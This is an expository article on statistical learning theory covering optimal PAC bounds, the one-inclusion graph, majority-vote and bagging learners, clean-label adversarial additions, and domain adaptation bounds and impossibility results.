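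A class can have a low VC dimension and a large star number. Thresholds on the line have s = 2, because on either side of the cut-off only the nearest of the listed inputs can change its label alone. Intervals have d = 2 but an infinite star number, since a short enough interval can pick out any one of arbitrarily many points. Suppose P is uniform between 0 and 1 and the target interval lies outside this range, so all 10,000 training labels are negative. A consistent learner may choose an interval that fills the widest gap between neighbouring training inputs. Its error is then the length of that gap, which averages 0.098%, while d/n is only 0.02%. Halfspaces in the plane also have an infinite star number, because a line can cut off any single point from a set of points on a circle.

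Assumptions about P can help where the class alone does not. Balcan and Long proved in 2013 that if P is isotropic and log-concave, every consistent halfspace through the origin has an error of order (k + ln(1/δ))/n on inputs with k coordinates. P is isotropic if the coordinates have mean zero, equal variance and no correlation, and log-concave if the logarithm of its density is concave, as it is for the normal distribution. Hanneke derives their result as a special case of a more general bound.

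It can also help to choose well among the consistent classifiers. A class is intersection-closed if, for any two of its classifiers, it also contains the one that labels positive exactly the inputs that both label positive. Axis-parallel rectangles have this property, and so does the class in the running example. The closure algorithm returns the smallest classifier that covers all the positive examples, which for rectangles is the tightest rectangle around them. For many such classes, including the one with at most d marks, Auer and Ortner proved an error bound of about

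e · (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

In the running example, this is 0.35% for δ = 5%, whichever P and target in C the adversary picks. For intersection-closed classes in general, their bound had an extra factor of ln d. Darnstädt removed this factor in *The Optimal PAC Bound for Intersection-Closed Concept Classes*, as did Hanneke in separate work.

Hanneke's proof uses the fact that the closure algorithm's error region can only shrink as examples arrive, because its classifier grows with each new positive example but never extends beyond the target. Suppose that after n/2 examples the error is at most 2Ad/n for some constant A. If it is that large, about Ad of the remaining n/2 examples land in the error region. These are independent draws from P restricted to that region, so the 1989 bound applies with sample size Ad and limits the final error region to a fraction of order ln(A)/A of the earlier one.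 Multiplying by 2Ad/n gives an error of order ln(A) · d/n, which is below Ad/n once A is large enough. The same A therefore works at every sample size, and the only remaining logarithm is ln(A), which is constant.

### The logarithm, the confidence term and the constants

The logarithm is necessary in the bound only for some classes and some ways of choosing among consistent classifiers. In those cases, it grows with n/d.

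The confidence term, ln(1/δ), applies to every learner, but it is added to d rather than multiplied by it. With d = 1,000 and a failure probability δ of one in a million, d + ln(1/δ) is about 1,014.

Constants often matter more than the logarithm at realistic sample sizes. Hanneke's general bound on the expected error of the closure algorithm, 68(d + 1)/n, has no logarithm, but it gives 7.5% in the running example, while the 1989 bound, which has one, gives 2.6%. Hanneke's bound becomes the smaller one only when n exceeds about 200 billion. To find the tighter bound for a given sample size, one therefore has to compare the explicit formulas, not just their orders of growth.

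### Why the error can fall faster for one fixed distribution

In the lower-bound construction, each light input has probability 1/n, so the adversary picks a new P for every sample size. When someone collects more data from one source, P stays the same. In the running example, doubling n from 10,000 to 20,000 reduces the expected number of unseen inputs from 13.5 to 0.09. The expected error of the worst consistent classifier falls by a factor of about a hundred, from nearly 0.5% to at most 0.0045%, whereas a d/n rate would only halve it.

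Antos and Lugosi show that this happens for every finite class, because for fixed P and f, the chance that any classifier with positive error stays consistent shrinks exponentially in n. The rate depends on P and f, so this argument gives no single sample size that works for every P and f.

Error can decay exponentially even when the VC dimension is infinite. Let C consist of all classifiers that label finitely many real numbers positive. The learner memorizes the positive examples and labels everything else negative. Memorizing works here, although it failed for the papayas, because the target has only finitely many positives and the training set soon contains each one that has nonzero probability under P. The fundamental theorem still holds, because an adversary who knows n can choose a target with so many rare positives that most of them do not appear in the training set.

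For many geometric classes, however, fixing P does not help. Consider thresholds, with P uniform between 0 and 1 and a random cut-off. The gap between the training inputs on either side of the cut-off has an average length of about 2/n, and the learner cannot tell where in the gap the cut-off lies. If it guesses the midpoint, it is off by a quarter of the gap on average, so its error is about 1/(2n). With k separate thresholds, each gets only about n/k examples, so the error is about k/(2n). This rate holds however large n becomes. Antos and Lugosi prove that for any sequence of learners there is a single target, under this fixed P, for which the expected error is nearly k/(2n) or more for infinitely many n. The same bound holds for halfspaces on k coordinates, since they contain a copy of this problem.

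### Why the bound is empty for large networks

Antos and Lugosi also apply their argument to neural networks. A network with one hidden layer of m threshold units on k features can reproduce mk independent thresholds. It therefore shatters at least mk inputs, which is close to its number of weights. With 1,000 units and 1,000 features, d is at least a million. For 100,000 training examples, d/n is then at least 10, which is uninformative as a bound on an error rate because an error rate cannot exceed 1.

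Large networks can often fit arbitrary labels on their n training inputs. Such a network shatters those inputs, so its VC dimension is at least n. In that case, no sharper proof would give a useful guarantee for all P and f. If P is uniform on a million shattered inputs and their labels are chosen by coin tosses, a training set of 100,000 examples leaves at least 900,000 inputs unseen. Any learner mislabels half of those on average, so its expected error is at least 45%.

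The same network may still have a low error rate on photographs, where the labels of some images are a good guide to the labels of others. A proof that it does would have to use some property of P, f or the training method that cannot be determined from d and n.

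## 1994 to 2026: learning methods that remove the logarithm

In 1994 Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth published a learner whose expected error bound has no logarithmic factor. The first learner to match the lower bound with high probability, up to a constant factor, appeared in 2016, and a proof that a vote among three consistent classifiers is enough followed in 2026.

### The one-inclusion graph

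The 1994 learner labels each test input separately instead of choosing a single classifier from C. To label a test input x, it pools x with the n training inputs and lists every labelling of the pool that C can produce. These labellings are the vertices of the one-inclusion graph, in which an edge joins any two that differ on exactly one input. The learner gives every edge a direction based only on the inputs in the pool, not their labels.

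The training labels then leave at most two possible labellings, one with x positive and one with x negative. If the graph contains only one of them, that labelling determines the label of x. If it contains both, an edge joins them, and the learner predicts the label of x in the labelling the arrow points to.

For thresholds on the line, the labellings of the pool form a chain in which each has one more positive than the one before. If every arrow points towards the labelling with fewer positives, a test input between the largest positive and the smallest negative training input gets a negative label.

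To bound the error, we hide the label of each of the n + 1 inputs in turn and have the learner predict it from the other labels. The graph depends only on the pool, so it is the same whichever label is hidden. The learner errs exactly when the edge for the hidden input points out of the true labelling of the pool. The total number of mistakes over the n + 1 predictions is therefore the number of edges that point out of the true labelling.

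Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth proved that one can always direct the edges so that at most d arrows leave any vertex. Any k vertices have at most dk edges among them, so by Hall's theorem, a standard result on matching, we can assign each edge to one of its two ends without giving any vertex more than d edges. We then point each edge away from the vertex it is assigned to.

The training inputs and the test input are exchangeable, so the test input is equally likely to be any member of the pool. At most d of the n + 1 members lead to a mistake, and the expected error is at most

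d/(n + 1).

This is called a leave-one-out argument. It avoids the union bound over labellings that introduced the logarithm in the 1989 proof. Li, Long and Srinivasan showed in 2001 that no learner can improve on this guarantee by more than a factor that tends to 1, which closes the gap of a factor of about six left by the coin-toss lower bound.

### A good average with a bad tail

Markov's inequality turns the bound on the average error into a bound of d/((n + 1)δ) that holds with probability 1 − δ. In the running example this bound is 2% for δ = 5%, but it exceeds 100% for a δ of one in a million. Haussler, Littlestone and Warmuth improved on it by splitting the data into about ln(1/δ) parts, running the method on each and picking the best result. This gives a bound of order d ln(1/δ)/n, in which the confidence term ln(1/δ) multiplies d instead of being added to it. In 2004 Warmuth conjectured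 that the original method already achieves the optimal order (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

*The One-Inclusion Graph Algorithm is not Always Optimal* (Aden-Ali, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2022) showed that the conjecture is false. Its simplest example has d = 1. C contains the classifiers that mark at most one of 2n inputs as positive, the target marks none, and P is uniform. If we ignore repeats, the training set consists of n different inputs and the other n are unseen.

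In any pool of n + 1 inputs, the all-negative labelling has n + 1 edges, one to each labelling with a single mark. At most one of these edges may point away from it, so each pool can contain one input that the learner would get wrong. This accounts for the average error of 1/(n + 1). Any input in the pool can be the one it gets wrong, so a learner can be designed whose mistakes are concentrated on a few training sets.

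Suppose the inputs are numbered from 1 to 2n, and a training set is bad if the sum of its numbers leaves a chosen remainder when divided by 2n + 1. Whenever a pool consists of a bad training set and one other input, the arrow is directed so that the learner marks that other input. This respects the limit of one arrow per pool because no pool contains two bad training sets. Two different training sets in the same pool differ by the exchange of a single input, which changes the sum by a nonzero amount smaller than 2n + 1, so their remainders differ. The bad training sets form a Varshamov–Tenengolts code, a construction known from coding theory. For some choice of remainder, at least a fraction 1/(2n + 1) of all training sets are bad, and on a bad training set the learner mislabels every unseen input.

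With n = 10,000, about one training set in 20,000 thus gives an error rate of 50%. At that failure probability, the optimal expression (d + ln(1/δ))/n is about 0.1%. Aden-Ali and colleagues extend the construction to every class on a countable set with finite VC dimension and infinite star number, which includes intervals and halfspaces with rational coordinates. For such classes, some versions of the method have an error of order d/(nδ) with probability at least δ, so Markov's inequality gives essentially the best possible bound.

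Other versions of the one-inclusion method do much better. In this example, pointing every arrow towards fewer marks gives no errors, and for intersection-closed classes the closure algorithm is a version of the method. *Majority-of-Three* describes a general fix, which is to run the method on the first n/2 examples, then on the first n/2 + 1, and so on up to n, and take a majority vote. The error of this vote is of the optimal order with high probability.

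### Why a vote helps

Voting also works with ordinary consistent classifiers. A majority vote of three mislabels an input only if at least two of the three do, so its error rate depends on how often two classifiers mislabel the same input.

Let h be a classifier with error rate p, and let g be a classifier in C that fits m further examples, drawn independently of h. About pm of these examples land in the error region of h, and g labels them correctly. They are independent draws from P restricted to that region, so the 1989 bound applies inside it with sample size pm. Within the region, g therefore errs at a rate of at most order d ln(pm/d)/(pm). Multiplying by p gives the probability that both err:

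order d ln(pm/d)/m.

The factor p now appears only inside the logarithm. In the worst case, p is of order d ln(m/d)/m, so the remaining logarithm is ln ln(m/d). For m/d = 1,000, this lowers the logarithmic factor from 6.9 to 1.9.

Hanneke credits this way of using the argument to Hans Simon, who published it in 2015 and applied it repeatedly. The bound for K classifiers all erring together contains a logarithm applied K times, and a majority vote among 2K − 1 classifiers errs only where at least K of them do. The number of examples also includes a factor of 2^(2K)·√K, so adding voters to reduce the logarithm further makes this factor larger.

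Simon's scheme with three voters trains them on the first third of the data, the first two thirds and all of it. Because the voters share examples, their errors can coincide. *Majority-of-Three* constructs a consistent learning rule for which this happens. When trained on the first third, the rule labels some intervals that contain no examples as positive. When trained on the first two thirds, it identifies the same intervals from the first half of its data and labels as positive the parts of them that also contain no examples from the second half. The two classifiers then err together at a rate of order d ln ln(n/d)/n, so Simon's bound for this scheme cannot be improved.

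### Overlapping subsamples and bagging

Hanneke removed the logarithm completely by taking a vote among classifiers trained on heavily overlapping subsamples. His construction divides the data into four quarters, S₀ to S₃, and makes three recursive calls, each of which subdivides S₀ further in the same way. Every subsample from the first call also contains all of S₂ and S₃, those from the second contain S₁ and S₃, and those from the third contain S₁ and S₂.

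The classifiers from the first call have not used S₁, so their vote is independent of the examples in S₁, while every classifier from the other two calls fits S₁. This is the same situation as with h and g above. The induction hypothesis is that the vote within each call has an error of at most A(d + ln(1/δ))/n₀, where A is a large constant and n₀ is the size of S₀. If the first vote's error is close to this limit, about A(d + ln(1/δ)) examples from S₁ fall in its error region, which is enough to make the classifiers from the other calls correct on nearly all of that region.

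If the overall majority errs on an input, at least one of the three votes errs there, and so do at least a quarter of the classifiers from the other two calls. A vote picked at random and a classifier then picked at random from the other two calls therefore both err on this input with probability at least 1/12. The overall error is thus at most 12 times the average probability that such a pair errs together. As in Hanneke's proof for the closure algorithm, the bound on that probability contains the logarithm of A but no logarithm of n, so the induction works for large enough A. With probability at least 1 − δ, the error is then of order (d + ln(1/δ))/n, which matches the lower bound.

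The recursion produces about n^0.79 subsamples, or roughly 1,500 for n = 10,000. *Bagging is an Optimal PAC Learner* (Larsen, 2022) showed that bagging, which Leo Breiman introduced in 1996, does as well with fewer. Bagging draws each subsample at random with replacement from the training set, trains a classifier on each and takes a majority vote. Larsen's theorem requires 18 ln(2n/δ) subsamples, each between 2% and 100% of the size of the training set. For n = 10,000 and δ = 5%, this is 233 subsamples.

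Bagging is hard to analyse because the bootstrap samples together cover most of the training set. Any two of them leave out enough examples for the argument with h and g, but a few dozen leave out almost none, so few independent examples remain. Larsen therefore compares the random vote with an imaginary vote over all possible bootstrap samples. Apart from a term of 1/n, the random vote errs only where at most two thirds of the classifiers in the imaginary vote are correct, and the rest of the proof bounds how often that happens. The theorem assumes the realizable case and leaves its constant unspecified, so it can't be used to predict how well bagging performs on a given data set.

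### The majority of three

The simplest voting method splits the data into three equal blocks, trains a consistent classifier on each with the same learning rule, and takes the majority vote. The resulting classifier may not belong to C. For example, if the three classifiers are the intervals [0, 10], [0, 1] and [9, 10], their majority is positive on [0, 1] and [9, 10] but not between them, so it is not an interval.

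In the running example, suppose the rule marks the first ten unseen inputs in a fixed order. Trained on all 10,000 examples, it usually makes ten mistakes, for an error of 0.5%. Trained on three blocks of 3,333, it produces three classifiers that make ten mistakes each, but on average only about four inputs get two or more marks, so the majority vote has an error of about 0.2%. If the rule instead picks a consistent classifier at random, two of the three classifiers hardly ever make the same mistake. The vote then has an error below 0.01%, compared with 0.32% for a single classifier trained on all the examples.

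*Majority-of-Three* proved in 2024 that the expected error of this vote is of order d/n for every class. Each block contains m = n/3 random examples. Let p(x) be the probability that a classifier trained on one block errs on the input x. Two classifiers trained on separate blocks are independent, so both err on x with probability p(x)². The probability that both err on a random input X from P is therefore the average of p(X)².

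The average is small because p(X) is rarely large. Let G be the set of inputs with p(x) > a, and let β be its probability under P. By the definition of G, the average error rate inside G is above a. But about βm training examples land in G, so the 1989 bound limits the average error rate inside G to order d ln(βm/d)/(βm). Both can be true only if β is small enough, which gives

Pr[p(X) > a] ≤ order (d/(am)) · ln(e/a).

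The average of p(X)² is the integral of 2a · Pr[p(X) > a] over a from 0 to 1. The factor a cancels the 1/a in the bound, leaving a constant times (d/m) · ln(e/a), and the integral of ln(e/a) is 2. So two classifiers err together with an expected probability of order d/m, and summing over the three pairs gives order d/n. For a single classifier, the integrand is Pr[p(X) > a] without the factor a, so the 1/a remains and integrating it produces a logarithm.

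The 2024 proof's high-probability bound, unlike its bound on the average error, still had a factor of order ln ln(min{n/d, 1/δ}), which was conjectured to be unnecessary. *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* (Rawal and Zhivotovskiy, June 2026) proved the conjecture. Let V be the probability that two of the classifiers both err on an example drawn from P. V depends on the training data, and the proof shows that it is rarely much larger than its average by bounding the average of V^q for every whole number q.

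For two fixed classifiers, V^q is the probability that both err on all q fresh inputs. Let p_q(x₁, …, x_q) be the probability that one classifier, trained on a random block, errs on all of x₁ to x_q. Since the two blocks are independent, the average of V^q equals the average of p_q(X₁, …, X_q)². This is the 2024 argument with q test inputs instead of one.

The next step takes the inputs one at a time. Write p_q as a product of conditional probabilities, each the chance that the classifier errs on the next input, given that it has erred on all the previous ones. Call this chance α(x) for a next input x, and let π be the probability of erring on all the previous ones. Then

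Pr[α(X) > a] ≤ (160/(am)) · (d ln(e/a) + ln(e/π)).

This is nearly the same bound as before. The new term ln(e/π) is needed because training sets on which the classifier makes all those earlier mistakes may be unusual. If they have probability π, the failure probability in the 1989 bound has to be smaller than about π. That failure probability shrinks exponentially with the number of examples that land in G, so the requirement adds only a term logarithmic in 1/π.

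Integrating as before, each of the q inputs contributes a factor of order (d + q)/m, once the terms ln(e/π) have been carried along from step to step. The outcome is

(average of V^q)^(1/q) ≤ 62,400 · (d + q)/m.

Now add up the three pairs, set q to ln(1/δ) rounded up, and apply Markov's inequality to the q-th power of the error. The error exceeds e times the resulting bound with probability at most e^(−q), which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ,

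er_P(majority of three) ≤ 10⁷ · (d + ln(1/δ))/n.

Multiplying out the steps gives a constant of about three million, which Rawal and Zhivotovskiy round up to ten million. With the rounded constant, the bound is below 1 only if n exceeds 10⁷ · (d + ln(1/δ)). For d = 10 and δ = 5%, that is about 130 million examples, and guaranteeing an error of 0.1% takes 130 billion. The 1989 bound for a single consistent classifier, which includes the logarithm, gives 2.6% at n = 10,000. For this d and δ, the new bound is smaller than the 1989 bound only when n has nearly two million digits.

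The theorem therefore settles how the error depends on d, n and δ, but it is no use for certifying a classifier trained on real data. The true constant may be far smaller, since the proof was not designed to minimize it.

An appendix describes how the proof came about. Rawal first found a longer one. The two authors then used OpenAI's language model GPT-5.5 Pro to look for a simpler one, and when they gave it hints from the longer proof, one of its attempts led to the argument above. In informal tests without the hints, neither GPT-5.5 Pro nor Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 produced a complete proof.

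For classes that contain no perfect classifier, *An Optimal Agnostic PAC Algorithm* (Mathiasen, Qian and Zhivotovskiy, 2026) uses a version of the one-inclusion graph to achieve an excess error of order √(τ(d + ln(1/δ))/n) + (d + ln(1/δ))/n. Here τ is the lowest error rate in C, and the result matches the lower bound for every τ. Ben-David and colleagues showed that for a fixed labelling rule outside a class of finite diameter K, the required number of examples grows at most like the cube root of K, up to logarithmic factors, when d and δ are fixed.

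### Correctly labelled additions to the training set

All these methods rely on the training examples being independent draws from P, or at least exchangeable with the test input. Larsen and colleagues examined what happens when an adversary adds correctly labeled examples to the training set. The adversary knows P, C and the target, and chooses which inputs to add after seeing n clean inputs drawn from P. The learner receives all the examples in random order, labeled by the target. The adversary cannot change the test inputs, which still come from P.

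Adding correctly labeled examples to the training set does not weaken the classical guarantee for consistent classifiers. A classifier that fits the enlarged training set also fits the n clean examples in it, which are independent draws from P. The classical bound of order d ln(n/d)/n covers every classifier that fits those n examples, so it still applies. In the running example, the guarantee would remain 2.6% even if the adversary added a million correctly labeled examples.

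The one-inclusion method has no such protection. In one example, the inputs form 2n pairs, (x₁, y₁), …, (x₂ₙ, y₂ₙ). C contains the target, which marks nothing, and for each pair a classifier that marks only its two members. C has VC dimension 1. P is uniform on the x's, and the adversary adds the partner y of every x in the clean sample.

Suppose the test input x is unseen. On the pool, a classifier that marks a sampled pair differs from the target on two inputs, so no edge joins the two labellings. The classifier that marks x and its absent partner differs from the target only on x. The graph so has a single edge, which can point either way under the limit of one arrow per vertex. A learner that picks at random among the permitted directions errs half the time on such inputs. At least half of all test inputs are unseen, so its expected error is at least 1/4 for every n.

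Without the partners, the target's labelling would have an edge for every sampled input that occurs only once, and at most one arrow could lead away from it. The test input would be no more likely than the others to have that arrow. But the adversary has given every training input a partner, which removes every edge except the test input's. The test input is then no longer exchangeable with the training inputs, so the leave-one-out argument fails.

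For voting methods, which lose less, Larsen and colleagues use the coupon-collector construction, in which at least d of about n/ln(n/d) equally likely inputs typically go unseen. They add one special input for each set of d ordinary inputs and give the special inputs probability zero under P. The target marks no inputs. The adversary finds a set T of d unseen inputs and adds a few copies of T's special input to the examples. The learning rule is contrived to mark exactly the inputs in T when the examples include that special input. This is consistent with the data because no input in T appears in the examples.

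For the majority of three, six copies are enough. With probability above 99%, the six do not all fall into the same block, so at least two of the three blocks contain a copy. The voters trained on those blocks mark the same set T, and the error of the vote is of order d ln(n/d)/n. Without the copies, nothing would make the voters' mistakes coincide. A constant number of copies also produces error of this order for Hanneke's method and for bagging. The result does not depend on the contrived rule, because a modified class produces the same error when each voter picks a consistent classifier at random.

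The adversary has to see the clean sample to do this damage. If they must choose their additions before seeing it, the clean inputs remain exchangeable with the test input, and the one-inclusion method's expected error is still at most d/(n + 1).

Larsen and colleagues leave open whether any learner can achieve an expected error of order d/n against an adversary who sees the sample. They have found no such learner, even for a constant number of additions, and no proof that none exists. Their examples do not rule one out, because in each of them a majority vote over all the classifiers in C, taken without looking at the data, makes no errors under P.

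## 1988 to 2012: why the bound fails when test points are arbitrary

The adversary of Larsen and colleagues could add training examples but could not control the test inputs. An adversary who controls them can cause far more errors, because the classical theorem limits the probability of a classifier h's error region only under P, and Q may give that region far more probability. How much of the guarantee still holds depends on how Q relates to P and on whether whoever chooses Q has seen h.

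### When Q stays within a constant factor of P

Suppose there is a number Λ such that Q(x) ≤ Λ · P(x) for every input x. Adding this up over the error region gives

er_Q(h) ≤ Λ · er_P(h).

The d/n rate becomes Λd/n, with the same logarithms and constants as before. In the running example, if Q is uniform on half of the 2,000 inputs, then Λ = 2. A consistent classifier with ten marks has an error rate of 0.5% under P and at most 1% under Q. The rate under Q is exactly 1% when all ten marks fall in that half.

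The inequality holds for every h and every such Q. Even an adversary who picks Q after seeing the classifier can multiply its error by at most Λ, and the learner needs no data from Q. *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, 2012) gives the argument in one line, but warns that the bound may become meaningless when no classifier in C is perfect. If the lowest error rate in C is 30% under P and Λ is 4, the bound is at least 120%.

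The condition is also strong. *Learning with non-Standard Supervision* (Urner, 2013) gives the example of a classifier trained on news articles and applied to legal documents. Some legal terms never occur in the news, so no finite Λ works for them. And no one can verify from finite samples that the condition holds for every input.

A weaker condition is enough, because only error regions matter. If f belongs to C, a classifier in C errs exactly where it disagrees with f, so Q(A) ≤ Λ · P(A) only has to hold for sets A on which two members of C disagree. Urner shows that unlabelled samples from P and Q are enough to estimate this kind of ratio over any collection of sets with finite VC dimension, provided that sets with very little probability under Q are left out.

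### When Q lies where P has no mass

Let P be uniform on 1,990 of the 2,000 inputs and Q uniform on the other ten. A fair coin toss decides the label of each of those ten inputs, and the target labels every other input negative. The target has at most ten marks, so it belongs to C. The training examples, drawn from P, are all negative however the coins fall, so the learner mislabels each of the ten inputs with probability 1/2. Its expected error under Q is therefore 1/2 for every n. Because this is an average over the coin tosses, at least one fixed target in C gives an expected error of 1/2 or more.

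The bound can fail even without a large shattered set. The two-input example behind the confidence term ln(1/δ)/n is enough if the input v on which the two classifiers disagree has probability zero under P and one under Q. For one of the two targets, the learner then errs with probability at least 1/2, however many examples it has.

Goldwasser and colleagues mention a lung-scan classifier trained on data from before 2019, which may miss abnormalities due to COVID-19 because no training scan showed any. *Learning When to Stop* (Goel, Pei and Wang, 2026) makes the same argument about programs that imitate an expert. If the test situations are entirely different from the training situations, even infinitely many labelled examples do not determine what the expert would do in them.

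A small overlap between P and Q makes little difference. Suppose P gives the ten inputs a total probability of one in a billion, so that Λ is finite but equal to a billion. A training set of 10,000 examples then contains one of those inputs with probability at most 0.001%, so the expected error under Q stays at almost exactly 1/2.

### When the adversary has seen the classifier

Let P again be uniform on all 2,000 inputs, and let the target label every input negative. The learner returns a consistent classifier that wrongly marks ten inputs as positive. An adversary who knows the classifier and the target makes Q uniform on those ten inputs. The error rate rises from 0.5% under P to 100% under Q.

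The adversary needs only one of the ten mistakes because, as Goldwasser and colleagues point out, it can find a single mistake and repeat it. They describe spammers who generate endless variations of explicit images that content filters fail to detect. Once one variation gets through, the spammer can send it any number of times.

The density-ratio bound remains correct here but gives no protection. Each of the ten inputs has probability 1/10 under Q and 1/2,000 under P, so Λ is 200 and the bound is 200 × 0.5% = 100%. In general, if an adversary restricts P to the error region of h, then Λ = 1/er_P(h). Halving the error under P doubles Λ, so the bound stays at 100%.

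### Which step of the proof fails

The 1989 proof compares the training sample with a ghost sample from P. A conclusion about Q would require replacing the ghost sample with n test inputs.

If Q differs from P, training and test inputs are not exchangeable, so the swap is no longer valid, even when Λ is small. Let Q be uniform on the first 1,000 of the 2,000 inputs, and take a training input and a test input from different halves of the 2,000. The input from the second half must be the training input, because Q never produces it. If the classifier errs on the other input, that mistake is always in the test sample, so the factor of 1/2 for this mistake no longer applies. When Λ is small, a simple fix is to keep the ghost sample from P, finish the proof as before, and multiply the final bound by Λ.

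When inputs from Q lie outside the support of P, fitting n training examples is no evidence that a classifier is accurate on Q. The chance (1 − ε)ⁿ of fitting n examples depends only on ε, the probability of the error region under P. A classifier that errs only outside the support of P has ε = 0, so it fits the training set with probability 1, even if it is wrong on every input from Q. Multiplying the bound by Λ does not help, because no finite Λ exists.

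The proof allows the classifier h to depend on the training set, but it requires ghost inputs drawn without regard to h. An adversary who has seen h removes this independence by choosing the test input based on h. A guarantee for every such choice would have to cover all inputs, so it could hold only if h made no errors on any input.

In all of these cases the theorem itself is still true, but the error under P that it bounds no longer describes the test.

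### Why more data and better votes do not help

When Q lies outside the support of P and the labels there are coin tosses, the expected error is one half, however large n is. Taking a vote among classifiers doesn't help, because they all learned from the same examples, which carry no information about those labels.

More data shrinks the error region, but an adversary who has seen the classifier can put every test point in whatever region remains. For example, when P is uniform between 0 and 1 and the cut-off is random, a threshold learner that guesses the midpoint between the nearest examples on either side of the cut-off has an average error of about 0.005% after 10,000 examples and 0.00005% after a million. In both cases it misses the exact cut-off with probability 1, so an adversary can raise the error to 100% by placing Q between the guess and the cut-off. The majority vote of three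 thresholds is also a threshold, so it has the same problem.

No other learner avoids this problem in general. In the lower-bound construction with d = 10, nine inputs each have probability 1/n and a random label. The learner mislabels each one with probability about 18%, so it gets at least one wrong about 84% of the time. Whenever it does, the adversary can use a mislabeled input as every test point.

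The exception is a target that the data determine completely. Suppose the target in the running example has exactly ten marks, and all ten appear in the training set as positive examples. C contains no classifier with more than ten marks, so the target is the only consistent one. The learner returns it and makes no errors under any Q. With 10,000 examples from the uniform P, all ten marks appear in the training set about 93% of the time.

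Sometimes the training data determine the labels even of inputs that P never produces. A parity classifier on k yes/no features labels an input positive if an odd number of the features in some fixed subset are present. Each training example gives a linear equation modulo 2 that the subset must satisfy. Once the training set contains k linearly independent inputs, the equations have only one solution, so the learner can label all 2^k inputs correctly.

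Parities show how much it can help to know the form of the labelling rule. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2023) notes that consistent guarantees require either overlap between the training and test distributions or a labelling function of known parametric form. In *On the Hardness of Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, Dong, Liu and Mao compute how uncertain the test labels remain after one has seen the data, and prove that this uncertainty gives a lower bound on the error of any learner.

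### Bounds that measure the difference between P and Q

In 2006 Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, in *Analysis of Representations for Domain Adaptation*, gave a bound that adds a penalty for the change of distribution instead of multiplying by Λ. Domain adaptation is the field's name for learning from one distribution in order to predict on another. In the form now usual, the bound is

er_Q(h) ≤ er_P(h) + div(P, Q) + λ.

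The divergence div(P, Q) is the largest difference |P(A) − Q(A)| over all regions A where two classifiers in C disagree. The joint error λ is the smallest value of er_P(g) + er_Q(g) over classifiers g in C. It is zero if f belongs to C.

To prove the bound, let g be the classifier that attains λ. If h errs on an input, then either g errs there too or h and g disagree, so er_Q(h) is at most er_Q(g) + Q(h ≠ g). The term Q(h ≠ g) is at most P(h ≠ g) + div(P, Q). Where h and g disagree, one of them is wrong, so P(h ≠ g) is at most er_P(h) + er_P(g). Combining these three inequalities gives the bound.

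*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) instead states the bound with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference |P(A) − Q(A)| over all sets A. But total variation also counts differences that no classifier in C can turn into errors. The following table compares the bounds when f is in C and the classifier has an error of 0.5% under P.

| Test distribution Q | Using Λ | Using the divergence | Using total variation |
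|---|---|---|---|
| Running example, uniform on half of the inputs | 1% | 1.5% | 50.5% |
| Running example, uniform on the classifier's ten mistakes | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Thresholds, P uniform on the odd and Q on the even numbers from 1 to 2,000 | no bound | 0.6% | 100% |

In the last row, P and Q have no inputs in common, but a threshold learned on the odd numbers still predicts well on the even ones. This is because two thresholds disagree on a run of consecutive numbers, which contains almost as many odd numbers as even ones. A lack of overlap causes failure only if concepts in C that agree on the training inputs can disagree on many test inputs.

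Unlike Λ, the divergence can be estimated from unlabelled samples from P and Q. Roughly, one trains a classifier to tell the two samples apart, and the better the classifier does, the larger the divergence.

Unlike er_P(h), the divergence between the two distributions does not shrink as n grows. The bound becomes vacuous when a disagreement region contains nearly all of Q and almost none of P, which happens easily with many features. In a 2006 experiment, Ben-David and colleagues trained a program to mark parts of speech in *Wall Street Journal* articles and tested it on biomedical abstracts. With about three million yes/no features, the estimated divergence was 1.796 on a scale that ends at 2, because the 2006 definition doubles the difference. On that scale the bound allows any error rate, while the actual error was 25.3%.

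Compressing the features can lower the divergence, but it may also discard what the classifier needs. A random projection to 200 dimensions lowered the estimated divergence to 0.223 but raised the error to 56.1%. A projection designed to match words that behave alike in the two kinds of text reached 0.211, with a much lower training loss and an error of 21.6%. These figures illustrate the theorem only roughly, because computing the best separating classifier is intractable and the experiment used an approximation.

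The joint error λ is harder to check because it depends on labels from Q. In ordinary learning, if a class cannot represent the target, the training error is high. Here, a function in C may match the target on P even though no function in C matches it on Q. Ben-David and colleagues acknowledged this in 2006 but thought it unlikely in realistic problems if C is rich enough, because the labelling rule is usually about as simple on Q as on P.

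### The impossibility theorems of 2010

*Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proved that a learner needs both a small divergence and a small λ. The learner may receive any number of labelled examples from P and any number of unlabelled inputs from Q, and may process them in any way. The labelling rule is the same in training and test.

The first theorem allows λ to be arbitrarily small but does not limit the divergence. It applies to classes that contain something like thresholds, meaning that on some set of inputs the classifiers' positive regions form a nested chain of more than two sets. The second theorem, which applies to every class of finite VC dimension on an infinite set of inputs, allows the divergence to be arbitrarily small but does not limit λ. Both theorems show that there are distributions P and Q such that, for every learner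 and all sample sizes, some labelling rule gives an error of at least 1/2 under Q with probability at least 1/2.

The theorem about large divergence needs only two thresholds that agree on everything in P and disagree on a single test input, with λ equal to zero. The theorem about large λ needs a target outside C. Let P be uniform on the odd numbers from the table, all with negative labels, and Q uniform on the even numbers. The target labels the even numbers either all positive or all negative. The learner sees the same data in both cases, and its error rates in the two cases add up to 1, so one of them is at least 1/2. A threshold can produce either labelling of the even numbers, but no threshold labels the odd numbers negative and the even numbers positive, so λ is close to 1 if the even numbers are positive.

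Ben-David and colleagues explain why a shared labelling rule helps so little. When there are far more possible inputs than examples, the training and test samples will probably have no input in common, so a single rule can fit almost any labels in the two samples. If both the divergence and λ are small, the 2006 bound already guarantees success, and assuming a shared rule adds nothing.

The 2010 paper also examines the popular remedy of giving more weight to training examples that resemble the test inputs. Let P be uniform between 0 and 1, with positive labels everywhere except between 0.85 and 0.95, and let Q be uniform between 0.95 and 1. No threshold fits all the labels. The best one under P labels inputs positive only up to 0.85, so it has an error of 5% under P but mislabels every test input. Reweighting makes the learner focus on the positive examples above 0.95, so it moves the cut-off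 to 1 and makes no errors under Q.

In the second situation, training and test inputs alternate above 0.95, as the odd and even numbers do, and the test inputs are labeled negative. The learner's data look the same as before, but now the unweighted learner gets every test input right and the reweighted learner gets every one wrong. No amount of data shows which of the two situations the learner is in.

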